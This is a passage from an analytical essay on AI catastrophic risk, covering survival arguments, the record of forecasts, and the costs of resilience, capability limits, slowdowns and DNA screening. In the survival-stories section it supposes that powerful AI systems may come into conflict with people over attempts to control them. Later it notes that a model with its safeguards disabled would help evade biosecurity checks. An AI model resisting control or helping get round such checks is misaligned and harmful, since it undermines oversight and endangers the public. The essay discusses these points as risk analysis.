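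The same correction applies to people who are nearly certain of doom. Suppose an argument puts humanity's chance of survival at one in a thousand, but the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and survival is likely if it is wrong. The chance of survival is then closer to one in ten.

The calculation is easy to abuse, however. Both 1% figures are guesses, and someone could attach them to Thorstad's future of compulsory Christmas carols and get one in 10,000 for that too. The second 1% is meaningful only if there is some reason to expect danger if the reassuring argument fails. There was little reason to expect the collider to destroy the Earth even if the argument for its safety failed. There is more reason to expect danger from AI-assisted biological weapons, because diseases have killed tens of millions of people and some people have tried to make weapons of them.

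### Asking how humanity survives

Critics of AI risk usually ask believers to explain exactly how disaster would happen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne turn this around in *AI Survival Stories* and ask sceptics to explain how humanity avoids it. They begin with two premises: that AI will become extremely powerful, and that if it does, it will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that one of these is false. They describe four ways that could happen:

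1. Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying us.
4. People reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Each story has its own problem. AI has kept improving, backed by large amounts of money and talent. A ban would need every country's agreement, but each country would gain by ignoring it. Powerful systems may come into conflict with people over resources or over attempts to control them. Monitoring has to become more reliable as AI becomes more powerful.

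Humanity survives if any one story comes true, so the probability of doom is the chance that all four fail. If each had a 50% chance of coming true once the others had failed, the chance of doom would be about 6%. A sceptic would need to give each story about a 68% chance to bring that down to 1%, and a 90% chance to bring it down to one in 10,000. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that someone who wants to rule out any significant risk would have to be unreasonably confident in the stories.

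This exercise is useful because it turns "it won't happen" into a list of claims that people can examine one by one. But the stories, like the checkpoints at which people could refuse to go further, may not be independent, because fierce rivalry could make several of them fail at once. If there were a 10% chance of one cause making all four fail, the chance of doom would be at least 10%, however plausible each story looked separately. On the other hand, a sceptic who is 99.9% sure that AI will never have the physical power to destroy us doesn't need the other three stories.

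It is much harder to be that sure over the few thousand years they consider. A reader could accept their conclusion and still think the risk in this century is very small, much as the institute's sceptics did. Their conclusion also uses a considerably broader definition of doom than RAND's, since they count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as failures to survive.

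Asking for a survival story could be unfair if people asked for one for every imaginable disaster. The carols scenario has an easy one, since nobody wants that future or is trying to build it. But companies are openly trying to build extremely powerful AI, so it is reasonable to ask what happens if they succeed.

The list fits misuse less well. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that readers can replace the end of humanity with a catastrophe that kills millions. But a perfectly obedient AI, which would satisfy the third story as many people imagine it, might help a terrorist who asked. To avoid a catastrophe from misuse, societies need some further safeguard, such as vaccines or well-protected power grids.

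### The record of past forecasts

Predictions of doom, like Yudkowsky's about nanotechnology, have a poor record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrongly predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. People who remember such predictions are right to want more than confidence from anyone who makes a new one.

The record of past predictions provides little evidence about extinction, though, because any prediction of extinction that people have lived to check must have failed. The record is more informative about catastrophes that leave survivors, and there it is mixed. Ehrlich was wrong about famine, but epidemiologists had warned for years before 2020 that a severe pandemic was coming.

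The AI companies have raised false alarms of their own. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, saying that people might use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards, and critics still cite it when a company calls a new model dangerous. Their criticism of the companies' judgement is reasonable, but the alarm concerned only one model and delayed its full release by only nine months. Criminals also did later use convincing machine-written text, the type of harm that worried OpenAI's staff.

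Forecasts of what AI will be able to do are easier to check. Early ones were often far too optimistic. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who expected in 1965 that machines would do any work a person can within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The archive collects only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews an early AI Impacts survey, in which 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones, and finds that six years later their overall view of progress looked about right.

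More recently, forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. Todd was also too cautious, predicting in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September 2026.

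Forecasters were furthest off about research mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers, whose median guess was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, until about 2054. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' 2025 study gave only a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of those problems by 2040. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its models had solved one of them. Marcus had dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast of such progress as "pure fantasy".

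Another group did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%. The actual result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. That miss is more worrying than the others because hacking is one of the abilities people can most directly misuse.

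Forecasters are also too sure of themselves. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. People who are this overconfident about a contest two years away will probably not do better on extinction by 2100.

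Todd's results concern forecasts of AI's abilities, so they do not show that forecasters have underestimated the danger. Most of the people who underestimated AI's progress in mathematics correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or economic output. Many people have to put an ability to use before it changes an economy, and the same is true of many kinds of damage.

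But forecasts of harm do depend partly on forecasts of AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimated probability of extinction by 2100 when they assumed that AI with roughly human-level general intelligence would arrive by 2070. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute consulted AI models, whose estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 also rose, by about 40%, on the assumption of faster progress over the next six months. To interpret a low estimate from 2022, readers therefore need to know how slowly the forecasters expected AI to improve.

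## Whether the harm can be avoided at an acceptable cost

The case for preparing fails if no measure would prevent much of the harm, or if preventing it would cost more than it saves. We can test any single measure with the break-even formula, but people have proposed measures for AI that work in very different ways.

*Resilience* is a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm from any source. A hospital that can treat patients while its computers are down will cope better with an attack, whether or not the attacker used AI. *Nonproliferation* means keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading by restricting who may build, release or use them. For example, a company can remove one ability from a model, or a government can forbid a release. A general slowdown would delay more capable systems whatever their purpose.

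| Measure | What it could prevent | Main cost | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | Damage from attacks and accidents of any origin | Money and staff time | Taxpayers and the institutions that need protection |
| Limits on capabilities or releases | Misuse of the restricted model, until an equivalent appears elsewhere | Lost legitimate uses | Developers and honest users |
| General slowdown | Harm from more capable systems, while it lasts | Benefits that arrive later | Everyone who would have gained, including patients |

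Hardly anyone objects to resilience, so the dispute is mainly about whether governments also need the other two.

### The case against extraordinary intervention

In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should treat restrictions on AI companies as a last resort. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it has three marks:

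1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before anyone has demonstrated it.
2. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or executive order.

The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs, especially if a less restrictive measure would also work. Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction. They consider export controls on advanced chips a modest step and think voluntary testing before release could be useful.

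They give two precedents for caution about restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making information online. The version Congress eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that it always be able to read private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption now protects online shopping and banking.

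The encryption case is a good warning that officials can badly underestimate the value of what they restrict. The bomb manuals are a weaker precedent, because a manual can't answer questions, correct its reader's mistakes or do any of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that the public accepted more government power when dynamite attacks led to wider FBI surveillance.

Their practical objection is that nonproliferation would not last. It has partly worked for nuclear weapons, at great expense, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or something equally hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, since the main methods are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. To delay the spread of a capability beyond those months, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed models, and perhaps the publication of research. If someone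 then found a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on these restrictions would have little else to protect it.

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, adds that inspectors would have little to inspect. Satellites can spot a uranium enrichment plant, and even a biological weapons programme may leave traces, such as a vaccination campaign to protect the country's own people. But a computer centre training an AI model can look much like one forecasting the weather. Koonin probably goes too far in suggesting that a developer needs only a credit card and a cloud account, because training the strongest models takes far more computing power than most customers could afford. The point is much stronger for finished models, because anyone who has the files can copy them in seconds.

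### Thompson's case, and what a few months are worth

The journalist Derek Thompson calls the original essay on AI as normal technology one of the best and wisest pieces written about AI, but is much more worried about the danger. Thompson writes that cars changed the world too, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses". AI systems gain abilities that even their developers did not expect, and may soon be able to build their own successors. Thompson cites a forecast by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, of a 60% chance of this by 2028. Thompson thinks a technology this abnormal could justify extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that Thompson doesn't say what those rules would be.

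Thompson is right that important abilities can arrive unplanned. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became good at finding software flaws without being trained to do so, because it reasoned better about code and could work longer by itself. But unexpected abilities are also a problem for limits on particular capabilities, because nobody can restrict an ability they haven't noticed. They are a better argument for testing models before release, or for slowing down.

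People who favour temporary limits can also answer that a few months may be enough to help defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan partly agree, saying that tests before release could give defenders more time to prepare. How much this helps depends on how long the defence takes to put in place. A software company can repair many flaws in three months, but nobody can rebuild a power grid in that time. The speed at which open-weight models catch up is therefore a strong argument against relying on restrictions permanently, but a much weaker one against a short delay that defenders use to prepare.

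### What early access achieved

Project Glasswing was an attempt to give defenders such a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic let a group of large American companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, use Mythos Preview to search their own software and open-source software for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and did not release the model to the general public.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared 13 of these companies with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars from using its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and disclosed about two and a half times as many serious ones. They also repaired reported flaws as quickly as before, even though there were far more to repair.

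The evidence shows that defenders could find and publish many more flaws without helping attackers. Before the project, attackers exploited about 1.4% of the companies' disclosed flaws within a month. That share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to the Chinese firms because the companies disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. For example, if attackers exploit 14 flaws out of 1,000 and later 14 out of 2,500, the share falls from 1.4% to about 0.6%. The evidence does not yet show that fewer people suffered attacks, though some of the repaired flaws might have been useful to attackers later.

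Mosk also acknowledges that Anthropic did not choose the companies at random and that a repair protects only users who install it. Outside researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, changed what they worked on. Those who had previously searched only the participating companies' software reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. This was a useful side effect because it moved skilled people to software the model had not searched.

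The head start was probably short. Mosk cites the AI Security Institute's finding that the best Chinese models were four to seven months behind American ones at hacking. If that gap held, models comparable to Mythos Preview would have appeared outside the United States between August and November, around the time British officials noticed more AI-assisted attacks. The timing may be a coincidence, since those attacks mostly used old weaknesses.

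The results for open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, are less impressive. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 flaws on Anthropic's public list, of which only 217 are marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of the same figures, points out that Anthropic had reported only 5,087 flaws to maintainers, and that it separately counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have published a repair. The repair rate is therefore about 0.6% if the 217 fixes are divided by all listed flaws, or about 12% if the 629 repairs are divided by the flaws reported to maintainers, which is fairer. Neither rate includes flaws that companies like Microsoft fixed in their own products. The project as a whole had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude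 Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Both critics sell or run competing services, but they describe a real problem. Somebody has to check each report, and many reports are wrong or trivial. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, spent hours checking five flaws that the model had supposedly confirmed, and found one minor flaw. When Anthropic later sent curl more reports, the project rejected 19 of the 34 that it published, according to VulnCheck. Volunteers have to do this work in their spare time, whereas large companies can pay people to do it.

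Anthropic (2026) conceded in October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It also launched a programme that sends engineers to help protect power grids, water systems and transport networks. Finding flaws is now cheaper than checking and repairing them, so spending more on checks and repairs would probably prevent more harm than building an even better model for finding flaws.

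### Removing abilities and withdrawing models

Developers can also try to make a model worse at one dangerous task, for instance by leaving material about cyberattacks out of its training data. Suppose the previous model scored 30% on a hacking test, and leaving this material out lowers the new model's score from 90% to 80%.

The removal would then cancel only a sixth of the improvement from one model to the next. A model that fails a fifth of its tasks instead of a tenth won't stop an attacker who can try again. If a model's hacking ability comes mainly from general skill with code, as it did with Mythos Preview, developers could hardly remove it without making the model less useful. But removing knowledge has one advantage over training a model to refuse. An attacker who downloads the model can't restore missing knowledge just by getting round a refusal, and would have to train the model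 further.

Companies that keep control of their models can block requests instead. Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the same request may come from an attacker or a defender. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a scheme that lets security professionals apply for less restricted versions. A bank can easily spare someone to apply, but a small clinic may not have anyone who knows the scheme exists.

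The US government used a much blunter measure on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered even those living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) links the ban to cybersecurity concerns.

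This order seems to have had all three marks of extraordinary intervention. It was issued in anticipation of harm, it restricted a company and its customers instead of attackers, and it came from the executive branch alone. Customers, including any who were using the models for defence, lost access for more than two weeks. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the resulting losses, or shown that the order prevented an attack.

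Project Glasswing and the June order both kept a powerful model from most people, but Glasswing let defenders use the model in the meantime. If nobody can use a model during a delay, defenders have little chance to find out what it could do to them.

Both measures also gave power to whoever chose the exceptions. Anthropic chose which companies could protect themselves with its best model, and Mosk compares the effect to that of an export control. In June, a few officials decided which products a company could sell. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that such powers would become permanent, because new technologies with dangerous uses will keep arriving.

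### Screening biological orders

Companies that make DNA to order can check each order against databases of dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. Koonin considers this a good model for international agreements, because few honest customers need those sequences and an attacker may have no easy alternative. Suppliers and their customers bear most of the cost, which is small compared with the cost of a pandemic. Kapoor and Narayanan also favour better screening, and would ask trusted experts to try to get dangerous orders past it.

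This argument supports screening in principle more than it shows that screening works. Koonin cites no attack that screening stopped, though someone who gave up after a refused order probably wouldn't tell anyone. AI may also help people design new sequences that don't match those in the databases, and testers have found that a model with some of its safeguards switched off would usually help someone evade suppliers' checks. Screening may therefore work better if AI companies limit such help too. Koonin notes that AI executives have signed an open letter calling for stricter regulation of DNA sequences, but that the letter does not mention whether such rules should apply to AI companies.

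### What a slowdown would cost

RAND's Michael Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because people would lose its benefits. Koonin's examples include better cancer diagnosis, faster drug discovery, higher crop yields and more accurate weather forecasts. Countries could give up nuclear weapons without taking away anything their citizens used, but farmers and cancer doctors would oppose a long halt to AI. Koonin doubts that any government could sustain such a halt.

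The number of lives lost to a delay depends on its length. In the earlier illustration, advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of the world's 60 million deaths a year, so a 90-day delay would lose about 1.5 million lives. To save as many, the delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 15 percentage points. If the catastrophe were extinction, a reduction of about 0.02 percentage points would be enough. Someone who fears a terrible but limited catastrophe should therefore usually prefer other measures, while someone who thinks AI could kill everyone may reasonably favour a slowdown.

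The figure of 1.5 million may be too high. A pause in building more capable models would not take existing ones away from doctors, and new medicines would still need years of trials. If the trials are what holds medicine back, a slightly later model may delay few treatments. If technology spreads as slowly as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves argue, a short pause seems less harmful, but also less urgent.

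A slowdown that only some countries observe would have most of the drawbacks of a global one and less of the benefit. Koonin calls rules that slow only Western developers "strategic abdication dressed in the language of precaution", and draws a comparison with climate agreements, which governments signed and then failed to keep when the costs became clear. This is a serious objection to a national slowdown lasting years, but a weaker one to a delay of a few months by companies that are already ahead.

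Resilience, by contrast, may bring economic benefits. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries should compare the benefits of AI after subtracting losses from accidents and attacks. In an invented example, one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $40 billion to such incidents. Another adopts AI two years later, gains the same amount and loses only $20 billion a year. The second country's total net gains catch up eight years after the first adopted AI. Spending on safety therefore need not put a country behind, though whether resilience pays for itself depends on how often things go wrong.

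### Whether alarm distracts from present harms

Critics also argue that if politicians spend their time on the risk of extinction, they may neglect harms that AI already causes, such as spreading false information, invading people's privacy or treating some groups unfairly. Swoboda and colleagues collect versions of this complaint from a *Nature* editorial, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and others, and reconstruct it roughly as follows.

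1. Discussion of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI. It also lets technology executives dominate debates about policy while they argue for regulating themselves, leads companies to steer public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus new laws on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the real harms of today's AI.
3. Therefore it distracts people from dealing with those harms.

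They find little evidence for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth, and could also have caused the alarm. Executives have influenced policy in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy did so by playing down the danger. Companies also respond to present harms that damage their reputation. In 2024 Google withdrew a feature that generated inaccurate and biased historical images, and its chief executive called the results "unacceptable".

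California's governor signed several bills on faked images and other current problems but vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

The second premise is doubtful too, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis which found that searches about AI ethics held steady or rose while concern about extinction was growing, and that organizations working on AI ethics kept receiving funding. They accept that there are some tradeoffs. For example, money spent removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction.

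This is a good reply to the claim that alarm crowds out everything else, but the evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024. President Trump has since cancelled Biden's order. Searches also show only that people are interested in a problem, not that anyone is solving it. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause, although the argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

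The complaint also applies less to some measures than to others. Protecting a hospital from hackers helps its patients this year, so it cannot distract much from present harms. A long negotiation over a treaty on superintelligence could distract from them more easily.

### Whether alarm has enriched the companies

Marcus thinks that ten years of warnings about the end of the world have made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors also take each warning as a sign of how powerful the technology could become. He adds that the people giving the warnings have raised perhaps a billion dollars for their cause without solving the central problem. He believes that at least some of the companies' staff are sincerely afraid, and he does not accuse the others of pretending.

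The accusation is plausible in part, since people who worried about AI's dangers founded Anthropic. But Marcus doesn't estimate how much investors would have given the companies without the alarm, which he would need to do to show that it enriched them. Companies that sell products to hundreds of millions of people would have attracted a lot of money anyway. Even if the accusation is true, it counts against publicity that makes AI sound all-powerful, and does not make a water company's defences less useful.

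It is a better reason to be careful about who benefits from a rule. An expensive licence would hurt a new company more than an established one, and could concentrate the industry. A requirement to report serious incidents costs less and gives outsiders information they can use against the company.

### Where agreement ends

In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan write that people with opposing views of AI already agree on three measures: transparency requirements for companies, audits of their systems, and legal protection for researchers who test them. Koonin would require the leading companies to keep records of their tests and incidents and share them confidentially with a government body, and would publicly fund research into how models work internally. *'Act now': Five Eyes warns that AI models specialized for cyber attacks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that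 the Five Eyes intelligence agencies called in June for a response from the whole of society. Better DNA screening and more help for hospitals and power companies also have supporters on both sides.

All of these measures would be useful even if the risk of catastrophe were tiny, so people can support them without agreeing on how likely it is. Yet Kapoor and Narayanan could not point to any concrete federal action on the measures they list. They explain that resilience requires legislators, agencies, local governments and companies to act together, which the American government is bad at. A president acting alone can restrict a company, so restrictions look attractive when nothing else is getting done.

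This explanation weakens their case somewhat. If governments won't fund resilience, its theoretical advantages protect no one, and a restriction that works for six months may be the best option available. But the June 2026 order suggests that governments are not very good at restrictions either.

Disagreement begins with measures that would stop a company from building or releasing something. Koonin would allow international bans only for narrow uses with few benefits, such as designing biological weapons or attacking the systems that control nuclear weapons. Thompson would let governments ban the sale of dangerous products more generally. People who expect AI to improve itself soon tend to go further, because they doubt that hospitals and power companies could ever keep up with it.

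Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions where they would stop, and whether they would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release. Those are fair questions, but supporters can fairly ask them in return what they would do if a dangerous model were due for release next month and the hospitals were not ready. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in their essay that restricting access might help in the short run, so they may not be able to rule out a delay.
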